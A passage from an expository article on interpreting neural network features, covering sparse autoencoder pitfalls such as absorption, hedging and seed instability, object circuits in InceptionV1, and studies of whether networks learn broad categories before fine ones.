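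Training makes some difference. Across 30 comparisons that also included cruder baselines, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 on the probe test and in 20 on the editing test. But the gaps are so small that a good score is only weak evidence that a latent is one of the network's own features. With tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE they tested found only 7% to 9% of these features, nearly all of them common ones, while accounting for 71% of the variation. An SAE may therefore have a good latent for dogs and none for an animal that appears in only a handful of photographs. Klotz and colleagues found an example in the birds, where the latents matched to purple underparts had no purple-bellied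 bird among their top images.

The evidence for vision is more favourable, but the comparison is easier. In Klotz and colleagues' tests, trained SAEs clearly beat SAEs in which every part was random. Korznikov and colleagues looked at photographs only informally, by comparing the top images of trained and random latents in CLIP. They found some clearer concepts in two of the four layers, but many ambiguous ones in the other two. Neither paper reports scores for the stronger baseline on photographs.

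### Do interventions have the effect the label predicts?

Gu and colleagues used a decoder that turns a network's embeddings back into pictures. They raised or lowered a latent in a photograph's embeddings and decoded the result. One latent's top images showed pale tail feathers. Raising it turned the tail white without changing the bird's pose, so colour was a better label than pose.

They then tested how well different kinds of evidence explained 1,000 latents for each network and set of photographs. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that can also look at pictures, saw two similar photographs and had to say which activated the latent more. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for one set of bird photographs and the network DINOv3:

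| Evidence about the latent | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A written label | 59.0% |
| Photographs with high activity | 64.3% |
| Photographs with high activity and pictures from the intervention | 65.4% |
| Photographs with high and low activity | 70.3% |
| Photographs with high and low activity and pictures from the intervention | 71.4% |

A written label was therefore not much better than guessing for birds, although it reached 74.1% on a set with more varied objects. The pictures from the intervention helped a little in most cases. Seeing photographs that did *not* activate the latent helped the most. Similarly, Martineau's viewer noticed the redness of the first ball only after seeing the white one.

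Gu and colleagues also fed the altered pictures back into the network to check whether the latent itself had moved in the intended direction. Latents that describe small patches did so in 64.4% of cases. Latents that describe the whole photograph, which the researchers steered by changing many patch latents together, did so in 87.0%. These figures measure how reliably the researchers could control a latent, not whether its label correctly predicted the result.

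*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) reverses the order by intervening first and taking the label from the result. It adds a latent's direction to the embeddings of a blank image and has a language model describe what the image shows. A label such as "a dog" then describes an effect on the model's output, so nobody has to infer it from photographs of dogs that also contain lawns and leads. But the description also depends on what the language model tends to produce.

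Sharma's experiment comes closer to testing what a latent does for the network's own task. Sharma zeroed eight latents with recognisable subjects, such as cockpits and landing gear, and measured the classifier's confidence in the right aircraft. Sharma concluded that SAEs can find partly interpretable features that matter for the classification, but that the evidence for an aircraft is often spread over several latents and regions. In a stricter test, researchers would use each latent's label to predict the effect of removing it beforehand. Removing "landing gear" should lower confidence most for aircraft that the landing gear distinguishes, and little for the rest.

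### Why doesn't a dog feature show how it developed?

Each of these methods finds an object feature by contrast. Network Dissection lowers a unit's score if the unit is active where there are no dogs. A probe's direction separates dogs from whatever else is in its training set, and an edited photograph shows the same scene without the object. A unit that was equally active for every photograph would not be called a dog unit, even though it responded to every dog.

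The researchers introduced the contrast when they tested the network, so it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the network acquired its dog feature by discrimination. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake with SAEs, because their sparsity penalty can join things that occur together. A latent for "dog on a lead" may come from association in the SAE, regardless of how the network learned.

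People also supply the categories. Network Dissection can only name a unit using its collection of labels, so it might label a unit that responds to brown fur against grass as a dog detector. What counts as one whole dog also usually depends on outlines drawn by people. The mask for "dog" covers both dogs in our photograph, so a perfect overlap would show that the network represents the category, but not that it separates the two animals. Researchers need other probes to test whether the network represents two patches as parts of the same dog. Even without a fixed list of labels, a person or a language model still describes features in familiar words. It is also uncertain whether latents are natural units at all, since they can split, absorb one another and differ between training runs.

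The most important limit of these methods is that they examine only the finished network. A dog response might develop before or after the snout and fur units it comes to depend on. If both orders of development led to the same weights, every overlap score, probe and ablation would give the same results. Ablation can show that the dog response now depends on the snout unit, but not which developed first.

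Researchers can study how features develop by saving copies of the network during training and testing each one, but the results depend on which features they look for. If they look for the finished network's dog direction in an early copy and don't find it, they might conclude that the early network didn't respond to dogs, when it actually responded strongly to both dogs and cats along another direction. If they use an SAE trained on the finished network, they could make the opposite mistake and describe that early response as "dog" plus "cat", even though the network had not yet separated the two.

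## Is an object feature one unit or a bundle of smaller ones?

One unit in the middle layers of InceptionV1 responds to cars. When Olah and colleagues traced the connections into it, they found units in earlier layers that respond to the windows, wheels and bodies of cars. Each of these connects to the car unit through a small grid of weights, with one for each position in the region the car unit covers. The grids favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, so a shop window above a car tyre might activate the unit a little, but a tyre above a window should not.

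This is close to Mill's account of a house, with windows and wheels in place of bricks and planks. But the weights also record where each part belongs, which Mill's lists of merged ideas leave out.

The InceptionV1 circuit for dog heads also separates left-facing heads from right-facing ones before combining them. Over three layers, it has one set of units for each direction. The two sets mirror each other and inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast. Later units respond to both directions. Olah and colleagues were surprised by this structure, since the network could have detected eyes, fur and snout without regard to their arrangement. They also found more direct connections from the parts to the later head units, so the two mirrored paths are only part of the circuit.

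The next layer has no pure car unit. The car feature is spread over several units that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs. These units form a different kind of bundle from the windows and wheels, which are parts of a car, because the dog units only help to store the car feature. If we count directions instead of units, the car is still one feature in that layer.

The evidence for these circuits comes mostly from reading the weights. Olah and colleagues ran a stricter test on simpler units that respond to curves. They set all the weights of a curve circuit by hand, and the result behaved much like the trained one. They describe no such test for the car or dog-head units. Their evidence that different networks develop the same features was anecdotal and covered curves and changes from coarse to fine texture, not objects.

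Later work on other vision networks makes the car unit look less typical. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on DINOv2 and SigLIP in three settings and sampled 640 latents in each. Li named a latent after an object category if at least half of its activity fell on objects in that category. Only 3, 18 and 65 of the 640 latents got a name in the three settings, and for the median latent, the best category covered 8% to 10% of the activity. A latent for fur, which dogs share with cats and sheep, would have no name under this rule. Few latents therefore correspond to a single kind of object, but many may correspond to parts or textures that several kinds share.

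### How does the size of the dictionary change the answer?

A small SAE might have one latent for dogs, while a larger one trained on the same activations has separate latents for terriers, hounds and puppies. Researchers call this feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a language model had one latent for a lowercase "l" at the start of a word and another for a capital "L". They don't consider this a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find and a probe that uses both identifies these words much better than a probe that uses one.

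The name "splitting" is a little misleading. Researchers usually train the two SAEs separately and then compare their descriptions of the same network, so no latent has divided.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose we have 400 photographs of animals, 100 of which show dogs. The network has one direction for "animal" and another for whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals. A cat or a horse activates only the first direction, giving (1, 0), while a dog activates both, giving (1, 1), because every dog is an animal.

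1. The dictionary we would like has an animal latent that adds (1, 0) and a dog latent that adds (0, 1). Each dog needs both latents, with a total activity of 2, and each other animal needs an activity of 1. The total over all the photographs is 500.
2. Another dictionary folds "animal" into its dog latent, which adds (0.71, 0.71). This latent can reproduce a dog alone, with an activity of 1.41.
3. The animal latent must now be inactive for dogs, or the reconstruction would count "animal" twice. An encoder that calculates ReLU(x₁ − x₂) achieves this, since the result is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog.
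4. Both dictionaries reproduce every photograph perfectly. But the total activity of the second is only 441, and it describes a dog with one active latent where the first needed two, so the sparsity penalty favours the second.

The network has a 1 in the animal direction for every dog, and a linear probe could find it, but the second dictionary's animal latent is inactive for dogs. The latent's top images show cats, horses and birds, so a researcher who looks at them will probably label it "animal". The researcher might then wrongly conclude from its inactivity on dogs that the network doesn't treat dogs as animals.

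Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a small artificial test with four known features. When the features were active independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature was active only if a second, broader feature was, the narrower feature's latent also encoded the broader one, as in the example. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features.

Chanin and colleagues then studied spelling in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S", but for the word "short" it was inactive and a latent specific to that word was active instead. The "short" latent pointed only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main latent, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing it had by far the largest effect on whether the model could give the word's first letter. Removing only the part of it outside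 the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect. So the latent for "short" was also supplying the more general information that the word starts with S.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds published by other researchers, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates it, because it counts only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes over.

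### What happens when the dictionary is too small?

A smaller dictionary creates a different problem. Suppose an SAE has only one latent for the same 400 photographs and uses the same direction to encode and decode. A pure animal latent reproduces the 300 other animals perfectly but misses the second number for each dog, giving a squared error of 1 per dog, or 100 in total.

If the latent instead points along (0.96, 0.29), each cat and horse has a reconstruction error of about 0.08, or 25 in total. The error for each dog falls to about 0.45, or 45 in total. The overall error falls from 100 to 70, so mixing some dog into the animal latent lowers the reconstruction loss.

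Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging and found it in artificial tests like this one. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because adding some of the dog feature to the animal latent doesn't make it active on more photographs. Hedging requires only a correlation between two features, whereas absorption requires one to imply the other. If two features seldom occur together, the latent for one can include a negative amount of the other, so a cat latent in a narrow SAE might represent cat minus a little dog.

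One experiment measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If the old latents were mixtures, the new ones should take over some of what was mixed into them. The old latents did change along the directions of the new ones, by more than chance would explain. The effect was much larger in SAEs with about 4,000 latents or fewer, but it was still present with 65,536.

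Widening a dictionary therefore reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. A latent that looks like a pure "animal" feature may fail to fire on dogs in one SAE and mix in part of the "dog" feature in another, even though both SAEs were trained on the same network.

### Is there a set of smallest units?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would settle the matter by finding a network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken down further).

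"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are complete by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes trained on the same language model, either GPT-2 Small or Gemma 2 2B. If adding a latent from a larger SAE lowers a smaller one's reconstruction error, the smaller one was missing something. For GPT-2 Small, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE had no close match in an SAE half its size. One of them responded to "make sure", and the smaller SAE reconstructed the model's activations noticeably worse where that latent was active. Other latents in a larger SAE describe in more detail what the smaller SAE already covers.

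Some latents in the larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller one at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of objects that each have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small SAE could use six latents, one for each colour and shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE could use nine, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, even if colour and shape are independent. So a larger SAE doesn't necessarily have smaller units.

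To test whether latents could be broken down, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" represented 49,152 latents using an average of four items each from a dictionary of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into items for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby included items for sport, Ireland and words that start with R.

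The breakdowns are informative. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five descriptions 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions, so an "Einstein" latent is not simply the sum of its parts. The meta-SAE is also an SAE, so it may merge or absorb features too. Leask and colleagues don't claim that its items are atomic, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

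Whether one latent is enough for a concept can also depend on the inputs that aren't examples of it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs, such as the embeddings of all dogs. A common type of latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out the dogs exactly only if a flat boundary can separate them from all other inputs.

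If wolves surround the dogs on all sides, no single boundary can separate the two. Several latents together may still pick out the dogs, if each excludes some of the wolves and only dogs activate all of them. But no set of latents can pick out all the wolves this way, because any latent that is active for every wolf is also active for the dogs in the middle. A concept such as "animals other than dogs" can therefore be impossible to separate, however many latents we require to be active together.

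Combinations also allow more concepts. With 100 latents, using one per concept allows only 100 concepts, while using up to two allows at most 5,050. Zhang and colleagues prove what suitable latents could do, but not that training will find them. Their bundles also differ from Mill's. Each part of the car circuit adds evidence for a car, but each latent in their bundles rules out something else, which is closer to discrimination.

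### Would another training run find the same latents?

Even two SAEs of the same size can learn different latents if their training starts from different random values, which are set by a number called the seed. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same data with different seeds and matched each latent in one with the latent in the other that pointed in the most similar direction, without using any latent twice. Many latents had no close counterpart.

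Li repeated this kind of matching on vision networks, with five seeds in each setting. Li called a match weak unless the two latents had a similarity above 0.7 in both their encoder weights and their decoder directions, where 1 means they point the same way. In DINOv2's sixth layer, 80% of the matches were weak, compared with 48% in SigLIP's eleventh. In DINOv2's eleventh layer, with an SAE half as wide, 21% were weak.

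But two latents that point the same way may still be active on different parts of a photograph. Li therefore removed a latent's contribution, ran the rest of the network, and recorded how the output changed. Li then did the same with the matching latent from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

| Setting | Matched pairs that passed | Latents that passed with all four other seeds |
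|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half width | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents, so the latents that passed are unlikely to be accidents of one training run. Pairs with similar directions could still fail, as 208 of the 512 strong matches in DINOv2's sixth layer did.

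A latent without a good match in another SAE might still exist there as a bundle of several latents. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents to the first latent's contribution. Among thousands of weak matches, at most 11 in any setting passed when replaced by this sum. So a latent missing from another SAE has seldom been split there into pieces that a fixed sum can recombine.

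Matching names did not reliably show that two latents had the same effect. Among the few pairs where both latents had an object name, the names matched in all 201 that passed and in 29 of the 30 that failed. Two SAEs can each have what looks like a dog latent, and removing one can still change the network differently from removing the other.

In the same layer of DINOv2, only 41% of pairs passed with the full-width SAE, fewer than with the narrower one. This doesn't mean that the narrower SAE's latents are purer, because hedging, in which a latent mixes correlated features, is worse in narrow SAEs. If the same correlations produce the same mixture in every seed, a mixed latent could reappear each time.

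### Can one dictionary hold both the animal and the dog?

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, tries to prevent absorption by requiring small parts of its dictionary to work alone. It might reconstruct each input first with 100 latents, then with those and 900 more, and finally with the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions:

loss = Σₘ (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ)

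Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, Sₘ is their sparsity penalty, and the sum runs over the chosen sizes.

Suppose the smallest part contains only the animal latent from our example. If that latent is inactive for dogs, this part reproduces nothing of the 100 dog photographs, for a total error of 200. If it is active for all animals, the error falls to 100, which reduces the advantage of absorption. But tilting the latent towards dogs still lowers the error to 70, because the smallest part is a very narrow dictionary. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found this trade-off between absorption and hedging in practice. They could improve the balance by changing how much each level counts in the loss, but some of both remained.

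Matching-pursuit autoencoders choose the latent that best fits the input, subtract its contribution, and repeat on what is left. If a dog's activations are (2, 1), with 2 for the animal part and 1 for what distinguishes a dog from other animals, the encoder first chooses the broader "animal" latent, which leaves (0, 1), and then the narrower dog-specific one. This order alone doesn't rule out absorption. If the dictionary also contains a merged latent that points exactly along (2, 1), that latent fits best, and the encoder reconstructs the input in one step.

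Both methods assume that broad and narrow features are related in some regular way. Kiho Park and colleagues have proposed such a relation for language models, in which a narrow concept is a broad one plus a difference at right angles to it:

dog = animal + d, cat = animal + c

Here *d* and *c* are both at right angles to "animal". Subtracting the equation for cat from the one for dog cancels "animal" and leaves dog − cat = *d* − *c*. So we could move an embedding from cat to dog without making it any more or less of an animal.

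The absorption example has this geometry, with "animal" at (1, 0) and the difference at (0, 1). The absorbed dog latent points along (1, 1), which is the direction of "dog" in Park's scheme, so its direction is correct. The error is in the animal latent, which should be active for dogs but isn't.

### Which bundles belong to the network?

The car circuit is the best case for Mill's bundle view because windows, wheels and bodywork feed the car unit within InceptionV1 itself, regardless of which SAE we use, if any. But the network may not have learned these features in the order it computes them. The mirrored paths for dog heads also show that a network can separate cases before joining them.

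The "blue square" latent also resembles Mill's coalescing, but as with "dog on a lead", the joining may have happened only in the SAE. The "Einstein" latent could have formed the same way, and its breakdown into scientist and German doesn't show whether the language model ever combined those parts to represent Einstein.

Feature splitting looks more like Martineau's account, in which a whole comes first and comparison then divides it. A separately trained larger SAE is weak evidence for this, because it never had the broad latent it supposedly divided. The hedging experiments are better evidence, because adding latents to an existing SAE drew parts of a mixture out of its old latents. James thought that we separate a quality when we meet it in new combinations, but in these experiments the SAE gained latents and kept training on the same kind of text, so extra capacity made the separation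 possible.

Park's geometry fits both accounts. Training could produce "animal plus a difference" by dividing a broad whole, or by first forming separate responses to dogs and cats and then a representation of what they share. Distinguishing these histories would require copies of the network saved during training.

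## Do networks learn broad or narrow distinctions first?

Using copies of a network saved during training, researchers can check whether it responds to all animals alike before it tells dogs from wolves. They call learning broad distinctions before fine ones progressive differentiation. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) proved that a very simple network learns in this order because of which properties occur together. That is the kind of cause Mill would have named, although the order itself looks like good evidence for Martineau.

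### Four living things and their properties

In their smallest example, a network learns about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The animals move, the plants have roots, and each of the four has one property of its own.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
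| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network has one input neuron for each living thing, a hidden layer, and one output neuron for each property. It is linear, meaning its neurons only add up their weighted inputs. Training lowers the squared error of the predicted properties. The canary's input is no more like the salmon's than the oak's, since each living thing has its own neuron. If the canary and the salmon come to have similar embeddings in the hidden layer, it must be because they share properties.

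A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the table into independent patterns, or modes. Each mode links a grouping of the living things to the properties that go with it, and its singular value measures how strong the pattern is. This table has four modes:

- The shared mode contains what the four have in common, mainly growth.
- The animal–plant mode sets moving against having roots.
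- The canary–salmon mode sets flying against swimming.
- The oak–rose mode sets bark against petals.

In such a regular table, we can find the squares of the singular values by counting. All four living things grow, so "grows" adds 4 to the square for the shared mode. It adds nothing for the other modes because it doesn't distinguish among the four. Two living things move and the other two have roots, so together these properties add 2 to the square for the shared mode and 2 to the square for the animal–plant mode. The individual properties together add 1 to the square for every mode. The squares are therefore 7, 3, 1 and 1, and the singular values are 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1.

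The animal–plant mode is stronger than the canary–salmon mode because more than one of the four living things moves and more than one has roots. If no two of them shared a property, all the modes would be equally strong.

### Why does the network learn stronger modes sooner?

Training has to bring the network's own version of each mode up to the strength *s* that the mode has in the table. The growth of each version follows from how gradient descent changes the two layers of weights:

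1. Let *c* be the strength with which the first layer passes on a mode, and *d* the strength with which the second layer does. The network's version of the mode then has strength a = c·d.
2. Gradient descent changes each layer in proportion to the remaining error and to the strength of the other layer: dc/dt = d(s − a) and dd/dt = c(s − a).
3. If the weights start out small and random, *c* and *d* are roughly equal, so c² and d² are both about *a*. The growth of the mode is then da/dt = (c² + d²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a).
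4. It follows that the logarithm of a/(s − a) rises at a constant rate of 2s.
5. If the mode starts at a₀, solving for *a* gives

a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a₀ − 1)·e^(−2st)]

This is an S-shaped curve. The mode grows slowly at first because *a* is close to zero, then fast, then slowly again as *a* approaches *s*. It is half learned at time ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s), in units that depend on the learning rate. If every mode starts at 0.001, the network has half learned the shared mode at time 1.49, the animal–plant mode at 2.15, and the canary–salmon and oak–rose modes at 3.45. The logarithm varies little from mode to mode, so the time a mode takes is roughly proportional to 1/s.

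This result depends on the hidden layer. Without one, a single layer of weights connects the inputs directly to the outputs, and a mode's strength *b* grows at the rate s − b. If *b* starts at zero, then b = s(1 − e^(−t)), and every mode is half learned at time 0.69, whatever the value of s. Each weight in this network connects one living thing to one property, so learning that canaries fly has no effect on what it predicts about salmon. Both networks can end up with the same table, but only the one with a hidden layer learns it in stages, because the canary and the salmon share the weights between the hidden layer and the properties.

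The proof also assumes that training uses small steps, the inputs are uncorrelated and the network's initial weights are near zero. Few practical networks meet all these conditions. But Rogers and McClelland had earlier trained a nonlinear network on a larger set of plants and animals, and it went through similar stages. It separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual kinds.

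### When canaries swim

If the network learned each mode completely before it started the next, its predictions for the canary would change as follows:

| Property | After the shared mode | After the animal–plant mode | After the canary–salmon mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Has roots | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Flies | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Swims | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
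| Has petals | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The network first predicts that a canary has the properties of the average living thing, then those of the average animal, and finally those of a canary. Its prediction that canaries swim rises from 0.25 to 0.5 before falling to zero, although no example showed a canary swimming. Saxe and colleagues describe the same error when the network predicts that salmon fly, and compare it to children who believe that worms have bones.

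They point out that such errors are a problem for simple associationism, which predicts that a learner steadily collects facts about each thing. The network with one layer of weights does learn this way, and they prove that it never makes these errors. So their theory counts against association if association means adding up separate links between things and their properties.

But the only information available to either network is which properties occur with which living things. The network wrongly predicts that canaries swim because canaries move, salmon also move, and salmon swim. Co-occurrence statistics also produce the order in which the network differentiates concepts, with divisions based on the most strongly co-occurring properties appearing first. This order is therefore poor evidence against association, although someone who saw only the hidden layer at successive times would see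 one cluster divide into two and then four, and might conclude that the network was analysing a whole.

The undivided stage also differs from the one James described. Before the network learns the shared mode, it predicts almost nothing. It has to learn that everything grows, which is an association. The inputs also never blended together, since each living thing had its own neuron from the start. The network learns to respond differently to things that were physically separate all along, much as a person may learn to feel two compass points on the skin as two.

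James's law of fusion does fit the finer modes. Suppose the training labels covered only growth, movement and roots. The canary and the salmon would then have identical properties, the canary–salmon mode would have a singular value of zero, and the network would never learn to separate the two. Very coarse training labels can therefore stop differentiation at the coarse level, at least in a network whose inputs don't show how things are related. Canaries and salmon look different in photographs, so a network trained on photographs might still represent them somewhat differently even if no label distinguished them.

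### Can a fine distinction come first?

In the four-item table, the animal–plant mode is stronger than the finer modes as long as the two members of each pair have more in common than an animal and a plant do. Saxe and colleagues found that, in larger family trees, the strength of a division generally depends on how alike things are within its groups compared with across them. If birds and fish were opposites in enough respects, the division between them could become stronger than the one between animals and plants, and the network would learn it first.

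This may help to explain why people learn the name "bird" more easily than "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues think this pattern need not conflict with broad-to-fine learning in infancy, because naming comes later and some names are more frequent than others. But experiments that control for frequency often find the same advantage for middle-level categories, so frequency can't be the whole explanation.

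A category can also be too weak to learn at all. Suppose *n* items belong to a category out of *N* items in total, and *m* of the *M* properties are typical of it. A typical property occurs in a member with probability *p*, and any other combination of item and property occurs with probability *q*. The theory then defines the category's coherence as

coherence = (p − q)²/[q(1 − q)] × nm/√(NM)

and the network learns the category only if this is above 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, a category of 40 items and 40 typical properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. With 30 items and 30 properties the coherence is 0.71, and the category disappears into the noise.

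In an old puzzle about categories, a learner seems to need to know that feathers matter before it can tell which things are birds, but also to know which things are birds before it can find out that feathers matter. Saxe and colleagues' network learns both at once, because each mode contains a weighting of the items and a weighting of the properties, which grow together. So within a single mode, it makes little sense to ask whether the network first joined the properties or first separated the items.

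### What happens when the network predicts words?

A language model's training data contain a table very similar to the table of living things. It records which tokens follow which texts, with each text's average subtracted. Zhao and Thrampoulidis noticed that their simplified model, if trained with a squared-error loss, is mathematically the same as Saxe and colleagues' network, with texts in place of input neurons and possible next tokens in place of properties. The time the model takes to learn a mode is again proportional to 1/s.

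Suppose the texts are "the thing that grows is", "the thing that moves is" and so on, and the possible next words are "canary", "salmon", "oak" and "rose". Subtracting each text's average over the four words removes the shared mode and leaves the other three unchanged. Learning the shared mode would not lower the loss because, as with InfoNCE, only the differences between scores matter. A language model with tiny starting weights already treats all words alike, so the undivided stage exists before training and the first thing the model learns is a division.

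Zhao and Thrampoulidis then trained a small transformer on sentences such as "The organism that lives in water is trout". After 20 epochs (passes through the data), it could distinguish sentence openings that any animal's name could complete from those that any plant's name could complete. It learned narrower groups, such as things that live in water or reproduce with pollen, between epochs 40 and 200. Nobody has proved the 1/s rule for the loss this network used, which is the usual one for language models, so the experiment adds a little evidence beyond what the theory covers.

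Their work also shows that networks don't always learn the broadest distinctions first. In another experiment, they trained a network on four handwritten digits, with 100 pictures each of two digits and only 10 each of the other two. The network first labeled every picture as the same common digit. By training step 13 it could tell the two common digits apart but still misclassified the rare ones. By step 55 its only errors were confusing the two rare digits with each other.

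The singular values predict this order. Up to a common scale, they are √10 (about 3.16) for the difference between the common digits, 2.35 for the division between common and rare digits, and 1 for the difference between the rare digits. A network can therefore learn a fine distinction between two frequent things before a broader one. Similarly, a network that sees thousands of terriers and hounds but only a few orchids and ferns might separate terriers from hounds before it learns much about plants.

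In the squared-error version, Zhao and Thrampoulidis could remove this order by giving each error on a common digit a tenth of the weight. This makes all the singular values equal, so the network learns every distinction at the same time, as it did in simulations. For a given network and learning rule, then, the order can depend entirely on the weight given to each example.

But this reweighting only corrects for frequency. In the table of living things, each of the four already counts equally, and the order comes from the properties they share. To make those modes equally strong by reweighting properties, we would have to give no weight to growth, movement and roots. Nothing in the training would then lead the network to learn that canaries and salmon are both animals.

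In ordinary text, the strongest modes often don't correspond to kinds of object. Zhao and Thrampoulidis examined the table for a collection of simple children's stories, limited to 1,000 words. Single modes made little sense to a reader, but combinations of the top five to seven picked out groups such as past-tense verbs and names of people. If a language model learns these modes in order of strength, it will probably separate verbs from other words long before it separates dogs from wolves. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also attributes the arrangement of broad and narrow concepts in language models to co-occurrence, but this again concerns what causes the structure, not the order in which a model learns it.

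### Do image classifiers learn "animal" before "dog"?

In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) tested whether networks of practical size learn broad or narrow distinctions first. A hypernym is a broader word, as "dog" is for "bulldog". They trained four kinds of network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 category names taken from WordNet, a database that arranges words from broad to narrow. The loss treated all 1,000 names as equally different from one another, and no label indicated that bulldogs and spitzes are both dogs.

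To measure broader knowledge, Malashin and colleagues assigned each predicted name to one of three groups: 522 categories of artefacts, 398 of animals and 80 of other things. A network that called a bulldog a spitz would still get the group right. Because picking the right group out of three is much easier than picking the right name out of 1,000, they also made three random groups of the same sizes for comparison.

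ResNet-50, one of the networks, took 6 epochs to reach 95% of its best accuracy on the real groups and 64 epochs to do so on the random ones. Its final accuracy was 97.7% on real groups, 87.6% on random groups and 79% on names. Since the random groups were just as large as the real ones, this is strong evidence that early mistakes mostly stay within a broad category.

It isn't a direct test of Saxe and colleagues' theory, however. In the table of living things, the inputs are equally different from one another, and the relations are in the properties the network has to predict. In ImageNet, the names the network has to predict are equally different from one another, so it must learn the relations from the photographs. Malashin and colleagues suggest that related categories share visual features, and that neurons which detect these features are active more often and so learn faster. If this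 is right, repetition again causes the differentiation.

They also tested two other explanations, and the results supported neither. One is that early layers, which respond to simple patterns, might be enough to recognise broad groups and might finish learning sooner. But linear probes on intermediate layers never recognised the groups as well as probes on later layers did. The other is that broad groups might need only the blurry outlines of a picture, while narrow categories need fine detail. But the networks depended on fine detail for the broad groups too, even early in training.

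A third possibility, which is harder to exclude, is that a network may separate animals from artefacts early because it has learned about backgrounds, before it responds to the animals themselves. Photographs of animals often contain grass, water or trees, and photographs of artefacts often show rooms or streets. The random groups don't control for this, because they mix the backgrounds as thoroughly as they mix the animals and artefacts.

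Malashin and colleagues also measured how closely the distances between categories in the networks' embeddings matched those in WordNet. The correlation rose quickly in the first five epochs, reached about 0.6 in the middle of training, and then declined. Late in training, a classifier can pull all photographs in the same category together and push the categories equally far apart, so that a bulldog is no longer closer to a spitz than to a lorry. Examining only the finished network would therefore miss some of the broad structure present earlier in training.

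Adding broad labels to the loss mattered mainly early in training, which makes sense if the network soon learns the broad groups anyway. The result also held for a smaller set of photographs with 100 categories and for a collection of texts, although the text network had been pretrained and might have learned the broad groups then.

### Do single features become narrower or broader?

Accuracy on groups of names doesn't show what individual features do. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, saved copies of a small vision transformer while it learned to label images with ImageNet category names. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each layer of each copy and counted how many latents in each autoencoder responded mainly to one category.

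| Epoch | One category | A small family of categories | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0 | 755 | 825 |
| 100 | 259 | 22 | 678 | 959 |
| 200 | 401 | 35 | 872 | 1,308 |
| 300 | 461 | 42 | 903 | 1,406 |

The share of latents for a single category rose from 8% to 33%, so features became more specific. But features for small families of categories were absent at first and increased alongside the others. If the network simply went from broad to narrow, we might expect these family features to appear early and then be replaced by features for single categories.

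This may be because Järve and colleagues counted a latent as a family feature only if it responded to two to ten categories that share an immediate parent in WordNet. A feature for "animal" would respond to hundreds of categories, so it would fall under "other". The 755 "other" latents at epoch 1 might include many broad features, but they could equally be features for colours and textures, or have no clear meaning. The table therefore shows that narrow features increase, but not what came before them.

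Each dictionary had 960 latents, too few for one per ImageNet category. When Järve and colleagues used a set of photographs with only ten categories, latents in later layers were more selective than those in earlier layers, but with ImageNet they were less selective. They suspect the results reversed because the dictionaries had no room for all the ImageNet categories.

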